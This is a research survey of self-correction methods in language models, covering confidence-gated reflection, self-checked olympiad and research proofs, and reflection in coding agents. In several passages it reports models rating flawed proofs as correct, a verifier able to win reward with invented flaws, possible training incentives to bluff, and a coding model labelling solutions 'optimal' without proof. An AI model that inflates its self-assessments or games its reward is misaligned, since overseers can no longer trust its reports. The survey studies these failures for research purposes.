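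The trigger can also act before the solution is finished. In *Reflective Confidence*, Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025) interrupted Qwen3-8B when its average confidence over a stretch of recent tokens fell below a threshold. The model then reviewed its work so far and continued. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, a vote over 32 such solutions scored 83.3%, compared with 70.0% for an ordinary vote. A control that kept the trigger but only made the model rewrite from the last sentence scored 76.7%. The written reflection therefore seems to have added something, although the difference is only two problems. Of the interrupted solutions, 65.8% ended correctly with reflection and 35.4% with the rewrite. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many would have ended correctly without interruption.

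### A judge that reconsiders its verdict

Developers use reward models to judge which of two replies is better, and train other models on the verdicts. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from Qwen3-14B that first gives its verdict as a single token, A or B. If the log probabilities of the two letters differ by less than 5, the model writes a reflection and gives a second verdict. With natural logarithms, a difference of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, so the model reconsiders any verdict given with less than about 99.3% confidence.

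Reflection is unusually well suited to judging between two replies, because a judge that rejects a wrong verdict is left with the right one. Nilayam's debaters, by contrast, often gave up one wrong answer for another. Zhu and colleagues also trained the model to reconsider. Each training example appeared twice, once with A imposed as the first verdict and once with B, so a model that always repeated the first verdict would have been right exactly half the time. The reward depended only on the final verdict.

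| When the model reflects | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| When the difference is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Reflection made 77 net corrections on RewardBench and 1,233 on RM-Bench, apparently when it ran on every pair. The gate kept about 70% of the average gain and saved the computation of reflecting on confident verdicts. As in Sun's main experiment, the gate did not protect accuracy, because always reflecting was even more accurate. The 82.9% in the paper's abstract comes from the version with no gate.

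Training with imposed verdicts may have helped most where the first verdict was usually right. On RewardBench, reflection lowered the accuracy of a comparison model trained without them from 91.2% to 90.0% but raised CAMEL's from 90.5% to 92.8%. But when both models always reflected, their average accuracies across the three benchmarks were almost equal, at 82.7% and 82.9%.

### Asking the model how confident it is

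Many harnesses have a model state its confidence after each step of a solution, then use the number to decide whether to go back. This works only if the number drops when the model makes a mistake and the model then responds to the lower number. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested these two conditions separately.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters. They made 15,200 attempts at GSM8K problems and medium-difficulty problems from MATH-500, eight per problem. After each step, a model gave one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far was correct. Theron kept only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts, so every failure was on a problem that the model also solved in other attempts.

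Theron located the errors by giving Claude Opus 5.5 each solution, with the confidence figures removed and a reference solution attached, and asking for the first wrong step. To test Claude as a judge, Theron also had it mark 200 solutions from an existing benchmark. It found the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and correctly passed 97 of 100 sound ones. Theron also checked 30 solutions from the experiment blind and agreed with the judge on 28. The judging left 2,017 solutions with a located error.

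Confidence hardly changed at those errors. At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. It fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of Llama's errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. Qwen and Mistral showed such a drop at under 2% of their errors, and Phi-4 showed none at its 57 errors.

Theron measures the signal by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step has a lower confidence figure than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin flip 0.5. The four models scored between 0.500 and 0.561 when Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution. This restriction matters because every step after the first error counted as wrong, so later steps were more likely to be wrong. The step number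 alone scored 0.69 to 0.74, so a harness that flagged late steps would have done better than one that asked the model for its confidence.

The second percentage added almost nothing to the first, because the models mostly repeated their confidence in the latest step instead of giving one for all the steps together. If a model is 95% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, it should be only 77% sure that all five are right.

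### Inserting doubt

For the second condition, Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step and either set both confidence figures to 95%, 50% or 10% or left them as the model had written them. Another version kept the model's own figures and added a statement that the step seemed to contain an error. Half of the runs used the ordinary instructions, and the other half added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the model's confidence in the solution fell below 50%. Theron did the same with sound solutions, using only the 95% and 10% figures. The models wrote a total of 27,568 continuations.

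The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and instruction | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Sound step, 95% | Sound step, 10% | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen, re-examine | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama, ordinary | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56.0% |
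| Llama, re-examine | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Mistral, re-examine | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4, ordinary | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4, re-examine | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% | 20.5% |

A bare "10%" led every model to repair more of its errors, although it gave no hint of what was wrong. When the same figure followed a correct step, every model lost right answers. Llama lost the most, 22.8 points, when instructed to re-examine.

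The models mostly responded to the number rather than the quality of the step. Under the re-examine instruction, Llama used words of reconsideration such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a sound one. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. Hu's Llama was also indiscriminate when asked to doubt its unanimous answers.

The last column gives the share of flagged steps that must be wrong for inserted doubt to help on balance. If inserting doubt gains G points after a wrong step and loses L points after a sound one, that share is L/(G + L). In the example from the start of this report, 140 of the 300 flagged answers were wrong, a precision of 47%. A monitor with that precision would help Qwen and Phi-4 but harm Llama and Mistral. Phi-4's figure of 20.5% is uncertain because it rests on only 18 sound solutions and the loss on them was not statistically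 significant.

Monitoring every step also raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, a solution with five sound steps has a 23% chance of triggering at least one. A false alarm lowers accuracy only if it ruins the solution, so Theron overstates the loss by counting the whole 23%. At Llama's worst rate of damage, the loss would be about five points.

Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors, not repairing them. The evidence that detection is a bottleneck is strong, but repair was also weak. Even when the inserted sentence named the faulty step, no model reached the right answer more than 43% of the time, and Mistral's highest rate was 14.2%. Some of those successes did not need the warning, since Qwen recovered in 21.4% of cases when nothing was changed.

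### Is the signal absent or unreported?

A model might have no information about its mistakes, or it might have some but fail to express it as a percentage. Theron did not compare the stated percentages with the token probabilities of the same steps, which would have been the most direct test.

The internal activity of other models seems to carry some information about whether their answers are right. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied three reasoning models on GSM8K. They separated solution steps that contained phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check" from those that didn't, and took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups, which they call the reflection direction. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the answer was right from activity along this direction at the end of the model's reasoning. The AUROC was 0.850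 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.772 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.564 for QwQ-32B.

Token entropy supports the same conclusion. In the Llama model, it averaged 0.734 in steps just before a reflection and 0.599 in other steps. The two ranges overlap heavily, but the difference suggests that the model tends to reflect when it is less certain.

These results make it plausible that Theron's models contain an unreported signal, but they don't establish that. Yan and colleagues used models with reasoning training, judged whole answers instead of single steps, and used a classifier trained on labelled examples. QwQ's score was also barely above Theron's best. QwQ answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, so the classifier had few errors to learn from.

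As with gated debate, uncertainty alone does not mean that a second attempt will help. When Yan and colleagues suppressed reflection in the Llama model on MATH-500, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on questions it usually solved, by 6.8 points on those it solved 50% to 80% of the time, and by only 0.2 points on the hardest questions, which it solved less than half the time. Sorting questions by their original scores may hide some loss in the hardest group. Still, a gate that triggers when uncertainty is highest may send many questions to a second attempt that can help them little.

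### Confident errors

An uncertainty gate cannot catch errors that the model makes confidently. In Sun's main experiment, 510 wrong answers passed the gate, about one error in nine. Even if the second pass had repaired every flagged error and broken nothing, accuracy would have reached only 95.8%. About 40% of the reasoning version's errors passed. In CoRefine's branching test, most attempts on 94 of the 120 problems ended in a decision to accept, and seven of those 94 problems still had wrong final answers. A gate based on stated confidence misses nearly every error.

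A stricter threshold catches more of these errors but also sends back more right answers, and the second pass may not fix the errors. When Sun also re-asked all the questions the model had answered confidently, the net gain was only about 38 correct answers, although 510 of the confident answers were wrong. If a model has learned a false fact or misread a question, it may assign high probability to every step that follows. A second attempt may start from the same mistake, so catching it takes external feedback.

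### From small open models to frontier models

Theron's models have 7 to 15 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning, so their near-chance scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Size alone did not help within that range, since Phi-4 is about twice as large as the others and its stated confidence was the least informative. The one frontier model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, located errors well, but it was marking other models' work and had a reference solution, two advantages that a model lacks when it checks its own new solution.

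Better reasoning could make the gate's task harder as well as easier. A model that checks its work while reasoning should remove many of the errors it doubts, so it may be confident in a larger share of those that remain. In Sun's results, the gate missed 11% of errors in the ordinary DeepSeek model and 40% in the reasoning version. This fits the explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because the ordinary model's first answers were so strange.

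A threshold also has to suit the model. Sun used the same thresholds for the reasoning version of DeepSeek and the two Qwen models, and the share of questions re-asked ranged from 21% to 65%. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training made the same base model less confident overall, so a fixed threshold would have triggered more reflection after training than before. When a developer updates the model, a harness that keeps its old threshold may therefore trigger second attempts more or less often than before.

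## Checking and revising mathematical proofs

Intrinsic self-correction did badly on questions with short answers, but it appears to work very well on proofs. In 2025, general-purpose models that checked and revised their own proofs, without tools or outside evidence, solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. This is the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that models can't usefully criticise their own work.

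### The Olympiad pipeline

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a program that calls one model in several roles. The program first prompts the model to write a complete proof and to treat a right answer with a faulty argument as a failure. If the model can't finish the proof, it should present the partial results it can prove.

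In the second step, the model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. The second call therefore gives it more tokens to continue its work, as well as a chance to reconsider the draft.

Next, the same model receives a verifier's prompt. It must check the proof step by step and report problems without fixing them, classifying each as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error is a false statement or a fallacy. The verifier skips everything that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The verifier assumes the step is true and continues checking.

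An optional review then removes complaints found to be mistaken. The model revises the proof to address the remaining complaints, and the new version goes back to the verifier. If the model disagrees with a complaint, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.

The program accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times out of five. It abandons a proof if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing, though the paper does not specify after how many rounds. Each run starts from scratch. The published code, *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* (Yang and Huang, 2025), launches ten runs in parallel by default, and Yang and Huang recommend 10 to 20 for harder problems.

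The pipeline solved problems 1 to 5 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (The paper gives this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) Gemini first solved two of these problems with general hints, such as to use induction, and later solved them without hints, using more computation. All three models failed on problem 6, which concerns tiles on a grid. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where a tile can lie.

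As a baseline, Huang and Yang cite results from MathArena, an independent evaluation project that had each model write 32 solutions and choose the best one for human grading. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena later ran the pipeline on a contest for university students held after the code's release. Gemini scored 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed it 3rd among 434 human contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd.

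The improvement is real, but it's unclear how much of it comes from criticism, because nobody gave the models the same amount of computation just to write longer drafts or more of them. Huang and Yang don't report the total computation used. A run that needs no corrections makes seven calls: a draft, an improvement and five checks. With Gemini, that allows up to about 229,000 thinking tokens. Ten such runs would make 70 calls, and each correction would add more. The baseline used 32 drafts, plus whatever computation was needed to choose among them.

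### Why checking can be easier than proving

One part of IMO problem 1 shows the difference between finding a solution and checking it. The task is to cover six points, (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), with three lines, none of them horizontal, vertical or parallel to x + y = 0. Finding such lines takes some searching, but checking the solution y = x, x + 2y = 5 and 2x + y = 5 takes only six substitutions, one for each point.

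Checking a written proof is similar when its steps are small. The author has to find a route to the conclusion, while a checker only has to decide whether each step follows from earlier ones, and can correctly reject the proof without knowing how to repair it. But some flaws are omissions. Another part of the same problem requires a proof that it is impossible for exactly two of the three lines to be of the permitted kind. If the argument leaves out a case, no single substitution will reveal the gap, so the checker has to notice it.

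This can't be the whole explanation, because solutions to school math problems also have steps, and the models of 2023 missed most of the errors in them. The models of 2025 were stronger, and the verifier's prompt was much more specific. The starting accuracy was also very different. Huang and Yang found that the quality of the first drafts was "pretty low", so revision had few correct proofs to damage. If 30% of drafts are correct, even a revision pass that is twice as likely to break a correct proof as to repair a wrong one raises accuracy.

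### A verifier trained on experts' scores

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, a model that checks proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier had to list the flaws it found and then predict the mathematicians' score. Its reward was lower the further its prediction was from their score.

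A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. When they added its judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, the increase partly reflects how well the verifier had learned to satisfy it. Still, the design also takes advantage of the fact that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

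Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as its reward. When the model wrote and assessed a proof in a single response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that the proof counted for 76% and the model's assessment of it for 24%. With this reward, the model earns up to 0.24 for a worthless proof if it rates the proof worthless, and nothing if it rates the proof perfect. For a proof worth 0.5, it earns up to 0.62 if it rates the proof accurately and at most 0.50 if it rates the proof perfect.

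The final model both writes and checks proofs. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, Shao and colleagues started 32 separate attempts per problem and let the model revise each one until it gave itself full marks or had made eight versions. Revision and selection both helped, according to scores from DeepSeek's own verifier. Average quality rose substantially as they allowed more versions, and the proof that the model rated highest on each problem was much better than the average attempt. However, eight versions of 32 proofs can take as much writing as 256 new proofs, and the experiment did not compare the two.

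For the hardest contests, the system kept a pool of proofs, starting with 64 and checking each one 64 times. In every round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its check reports, favouring reports of problems, and wrote a new version from each proof-report pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. This process could produce up to 8,192 revised proofs for one problem, which would require more than half a million checks if each also received 64.

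Mathematicians graded the best-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. For the problems it solved fully, its proofs passed all 64 checks, and on the others it typically identified real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier works on contest problems. To pass all 64 checks even half the time, a correct proof must pass each one about 99% of the time, so false alarms on these proofs must have been rare.

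### Aletheia and the separation of roles

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser, all of which call a Gemini model. According to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), the Verifier outputs a correct proof, sends one with minor flaws to the Reviser, and returns a critically flawed one to the Generator, which starts again. If no proof passes before a preset limit, Aletheia can report that it found no solution.

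The Verifier is separated more by context than by training. It checks the finished proof without the long reasoning that led to it, and Feng and colleagues found that the model then recognised flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that the long reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported. Either explanation would fit Tsui's finding that models correct many more errors in a user's message than in their own reply.

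The closest comparison between Aletheia and sampling is with Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same base model but explores several ideas in parallel. On 30 Olympiad-level problems, Deep Think scored about 90% with its largest compute budget, while Aletheia scored 93% with less computation. On PhD-level exercises, Deep Think scored roughly 38% and Aletheia roughly 46%. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of those exercises, and more than 82% of its answers were correct.

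Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved from a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. This comparison overstates the value of revision because it left out any problems that Aletheia had failed to solve but Deep Think might have solved. Deep Think solved only one of the five problems whose answers Aletheia had found in published papers, but seven of the other eight. Much of the gap may therefore come from Aletheia's ability to search the literature.

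Search greatly reduced the number of invented papers cited in Aletheia's proofs, but the model still cited real papers for results they do not contain.

### Errors that the verifier shares

Those 13 successes came from a run on 700 Erdős problems in December 2025. Aletheia returned 212 proofs that its Verifier had passed, and mathematicians could classify 200 of them as right or wrong. Of these, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but trivial or beside the point, because they relied on an interpretation of the question that Erdős plainly did not intend, and the remaining 13 answered the intended question.

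The Verifier filtered out many flawed proofs. Of the 625 problems for which Aletheia had no valid proof, it returned nothing for 488 and a flawed proof for the other 137, or 22%. But most of the problems were too hard for Aletheia, and even a fairly selective check will then pass more wrong proofs than right ones. Retries make this worse: if each new flawed draft has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is 40%.

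Requiring a proof to pass several checks helps only with mistakes that the model sometimes notices. Suppose 10% of flawed proofs contain a mistake the model never notices, and each check passes the other flawed proofs 30% of the time. One check lets through 37% of the flawed proofs, five let through 10.2%, and 64 still let through 10%. The 50 misread questions are probably mistakes the model never notices, since a verifier that reads the question the same way as the author will find nothing wrong with the proof.

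FirstProof is a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians withheld until a deadline in February 2026. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia on the problems, then used Deep Think for one more check that rated each result correct, fixable or wrong. This check rejected one proof as wrong and rated one version's proof of problem 7 fixable. The model revised that proof and returned it, but the experts found a fatal flaw in the revised version. It applied a rule about the Euler characteristic, a property of spaces, without showing that the space met the rule's conditions.

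Each version answered the same six problems and declined the other four. By majority opinion, four of the first version's answers and five of the second's were right. The often-quoted score of six out of ten counts the better answer to each problem, which Feng and colleagues chose using their own expertise. Two of the seven experts thought the chosen proof for problem 8 was incomplete.

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested how well models judge their own work on 86 competition problems with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems, but chose a right answer on only 41.9%. Having a stronger model from another family choose instead raised that share by 3.5 points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. A second model can therefore remove some shared errors, but only if it's good enough. These models chose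 among final answers without DeepSeek's special training, which may explain why they did worse.

### Lean as an exit test

Unlike these critics, a formal proof checker is an ordinary program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. In Lean, the best-known checker in this work, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. An error message from Lean is external feedback. Lean gives the same result every time and doesn't overlook the same errors as the model, so it is a far stronger exit test than five or 64 judgments from one model. Writing formal proofs is laborious, but it need not make a system much less capable. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems.

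Lean checks a proof against the formal statement someone has written, which may differ from what mathematicians meant. It would have accepted the 50 misdirected Erdős proofs if the formal statements had contained the same misreading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a survey from 2026, records that OpenAI released results on ten open problems on 1 August 2026, all with Lean certificates. They came from Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a construction of non-sofic groups, whose existence was a central open question in group theory. Someone still has to check that the formal statements match the intended theorems, but as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, this means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages of proof.

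When a proof has no formal version, experts have to make the final check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on the FirstProof problems is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI had called six of its solutions highly likely to be correct, but according to Feng and colleagues, others soon found a flaw in one of them.

A certificate also can't show how a model found its proof. Willison (2026) reports that each of the ten August results cost less than $2,000, but points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In May 2026, what OpenAI describes as a general-purpose reasoning model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about points at unit distance, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Such a model might criticise its drafts in a separate step, check its work as it reasons, or make many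 attempts. A correct proof is compatible with all three, and the same is true of the AI proofs of autumn 2026. No developer has described a critique loop behind these proofs, so they are evidence of what models can prove, but not that such a loop was used.

### How close the loops come to a recovery state

The three documented systems have most parts of a recovery state, but none has a test for whether to check a draft.

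| Part | Olympiad pipeline | DeepSeekMath-V2 search | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | None, every draft goes to the verifier | None, every draft goes to the verifier | None, every draft goes to the Verifier |
| Repair actions | Correct errors, fill gaps, reword | Rewrite a proof using a report on it | Revise minor flaws, restart after critical ones |
| Budget | No stated number of rounds | 16 rounds | Preset limit on attempts |
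| Exit test | Five passes out of five | 64 passes out of 64 | Verifier's approval |
| Fallback | Report failure | Best-scoring proof | Report no solution |

These systems check every proof but already revise a proof only if it fails the check, except in the Olympiad pipeline's initial improvement step. Aletheia also matches the repair to the severity of the flaw.

Adding a gate to decide which drafts the verifier checks would save little on problems like these. If nine drafts in ten are flawed, even a perfect gate would spare only one draft in ten from checking, and a poor one would let flawed proofs go unchecked. The exit test is the weaker part. Aletheia finished the Erdős run in about a week, but a team of mathematicians then needed until 21 December just to narrow its 212 approved proofs to a number that the specialists could examine.

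## Reflection after a failed test in programming agents

Running a program can be enough to check it, without the careful reader that a written proof needs. A failed test provides external feedback and can also serve as the gate for reflection. However, the gate is only as good as the test, and the model often has to write the test as well as the program.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Reflexion, an early system of this kind by Shinn and colleagues, had GPT-4 write up to six tests from the problem description. If the program passed them all, the system submitted it. Otherwise, the model wrote a lesson from the failure and tried again with the lesson, the old code and the test results in its prompt. This raised GPT-4's score on the short Python problems of HumanEval from 80% to 91%, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar collection.

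The tests were less reliable on MBPP than on HumanEval. Some were too weak, so wrong programs passed and the loop ended early. Of the programs that passed their tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Other tests expected the wrong output, so correct programs failed. Of the programs that failed their tests, 40% were correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP, so most failures on MBPP were false alarms. Shinn and colleagues considered false alarms the lesser problem because the model might identify the bad test and keep its code.

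Revising a program after it fails tests the model wrote itself can make the program worse. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had four models write ten tests for each problem. On HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the correct expected output in 89% of its tests, but only 57% of its sets of tests were free of errors, and one bad test is enough to fail a correct program. After one revision based on the details of the failed tests, its score fell from 94.5% to 87.2%. With the benchmark's own tests, it rose to 97.0%. When the model was told only that its program had failed its own tests, the score fell only to 93.9%, probably because the model then had no false output to aim for. On harder competition problems, GPT-4o gained 3.3 points from its own tests when it saw only the verdict. Fewer of its first programs were correct,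 so more of the failures were real.

Newer agents face the same difficulty. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects on which hidden tests determine whether a repair counts. One agent writes a test from the bug report without seeing any attempted repair. The harness accepts the test only if it fails cleanly on the buggy code, then freezes it so that a second agent can't change it while repairing the code. The second agent can revise its first patch up to five times, and the loop ends when a patch passes. It may also submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong. After the fifth revision, the latest patch is submitted whether or not it passes.

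The table shows how the source of the test affected one repair agent, Qwen-3.5-35B. A test counts as valid here if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the official repair.

| Source of the test | Issues with a valid test | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
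| Official test | – | 69.4% |

Qwen's own tests made the agent perform worse than it did with no tests, even though each test was first checked to confirm that it failed on the buggy code. This check cannot filter out a test that requires the wrong behaviour, because the buggy code fails that test too. A valid test may also cover too little of the required behaviour. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score by only 0.7 points, while the official tests raised it by 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that issues in that benchmark involve more behaviours than one set of generated tests covers.

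ExecCritic has most of the parts of a recovery state, including a restriction on what the repair agent may edit. Its weakest part is the fallback. When the budget runs out, the harness submits the latest patch, even though the first patch may have been correct and failed only because the test was wrong.

Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the written lesson helps when the agent already has tests. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with both tests and lessons. It stayed at 60% with tests alone and fell to 52% with lessons alone, because without tests it had to keep revising programs without knowing which ones already worked. Each of these gaps is four problems, so they are weak evidence that the lessons added anything beyond the tests.

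### Reflection compared with a fresh attempt

An agent whose program fails can start again instead of reflecting on the failure, and the new attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. A fair test of reflection therefore has to compare it with starting again. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 12 models on 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting stock into the widths customers have ordered while using as few lengths as possible. The agent had to write a solver using a prescribed method that splits the problem into a master problem and subproblems that exchange information.

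To pass, a solver had to run within 60 seconds, return a feasible solution by the prescribed method, and come within 1% of the best possible value. A GPT-6 Astra judge read the code to verify the method.

Of the 972 first attempts, 119 failed. Cheng and colleagues retried each failure in two ways. Under regeneration, the model received the original task again in a new session, with no information about the earlier attempt. Under reflection, a separate call to the same model read the failed code, the execution log, the returned solution and the judge's reasons, and wrote advice. The next attempt received the advice and the old code. One reflection retry solved 94 of the 119 cases (79%), and one regeneration retry solved 67 (56%). After ten attempts in all, reflection had solved 117 cases and regeneration 110.

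The published success rates give the following counts for each model.

| Model | Failed first attempts | Solved by regeneration | Solved by reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Four other models | 11 | 10 | 11 |

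Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for 17 of the 27 extra cases. Its habitual error was to label solutions "optimal" without proving that nothing better existed. In one cutting problem, its solver found a plan that used 87 pieces of stock, which was the best possible. But the solver had compared only plans built from the cutting patterns it had generated, so it had not ruled out a better plan that used another pattern. The judge identified the line of code that assigned the label. After reflection, the model returned the same 87-piece result and added a check against a lower bound. Without reflection, it repeated the error in all ten attempts, although the original instructions prohibited it.

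If such unproven claims count as passes, reflection's lead shrinks from 27 cases to 8. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were inadequate solutions, after which it was told only that the value missed the target. Reflection gave it no advantage at that stage. Across all models, the next reflection attempt succeeded after 41 of 44 rejections by the judge, but after only 25 of 64 inadequate solutions. The precision of the feedback probably explains part of this gap, but correcting a label is also much easier than improving an algorithm.

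The experiment by Cheng and colleagues therefore measures the combined value of the old code, the judge's reasons and the written advice. A third arm that received the old code and the judge's reasons, but no advice, would have shown whether reflecting on them added anything.

The gate was also better than most deployed systems could have, because its third check relied on the stored optimum, which is an answer key. No successful attempt was at risk of revision. A deployed system could still have a judge read the code, and this made a difference here, since 93 of the 108 attempts the judge rejected would have passed every check on their output.

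Showing an agent its failure does not guarantee that its next edit will address that failure. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed 145 edits by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code after a failed task. The edited agents solved 8.3% of the tasks that had prompted the edits and 11.6% of the other tasks that had failed. The edits therefore gave no detectable advantage on the tasks that prompted them, though a large advantage was unlikely because the system requests general improvements. In separate experiments with small models, performance on new questions improved mainly where the failures had an identifiable cause that an edit could remove.

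### Learning when to reconsider

DecompGym judges an attempt only after it is finished, but an agent repairing a large code repository needs to reconsider partway through. It may take more than a hundred steps, and a wrong assumption at step 30 can spoil everything after it. *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a "critique-to-action handoff gap", in which an agent may diagnose a failure correctly and then carry on as before.

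RIPPLE trains Qwen3.5-27B to recover without a separate critic. During a task, the trained model can write a marker that opens a critique, followed by a diagnosis and corrective actions. Because the training changes the model's weights, RIPPLE is not purely an inference-time method.

A teacher model generates examples using only what had happened up to a given step, so it cannot rely on hindsight. If it finds that a correctable mistake is already visible, it identifies the evidence, the failed assumption and the direction of the repair. In one illustration, a test expects a timeout of 5 and gets 30. The teacher traces this to the program reading the user's setting and then overwriting it with the default, and recommends giving the user's setting priority. In another, a request to a package index times out, and the teacher abstains because this does not show that anything is wrong with the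 code. Tool errors are common enough for the distinction to matter. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24,510 of the 177,700 tool responses logged across nine agent benchmarks were errors.

The model first imitates runs that contain the teacher's critiques. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completed tasks, but a completed task says little about whether a particular critique helped. RIPPLE therefore checks each stage separately:

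- The trigger has to come close to the step at which the teacher first saw the mistake.
- The diagnosis has to agree with the teacher's and cite evidence that is present in the run.
- The actions have to follow the diagnosis and make at least one failing test pass without breaking others.

A stage shares the credit for a successful run only if it passed its check, and shares the blame for an unsuccessful run only if it failed its check. The tests for the third check run in the background, and the model never sees their results.

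On SWE-bench Pro, the trained model resolved 57.3% of issues, compared with 50.8% for the original. It also gained 4.8 points on a multilingual benchmark and 6.4 on a broader set of programming tasks. Its 1.3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified was within the margin of error. The original model made correctable mistakes in 17.8% of its runs on Verified and 43.6% on Pro, so Verified offered fewer mistakes to recover from. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result reached 54.5% on Pro, so much of the gain there came from training in general.

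### Reflection on a fixed schedule

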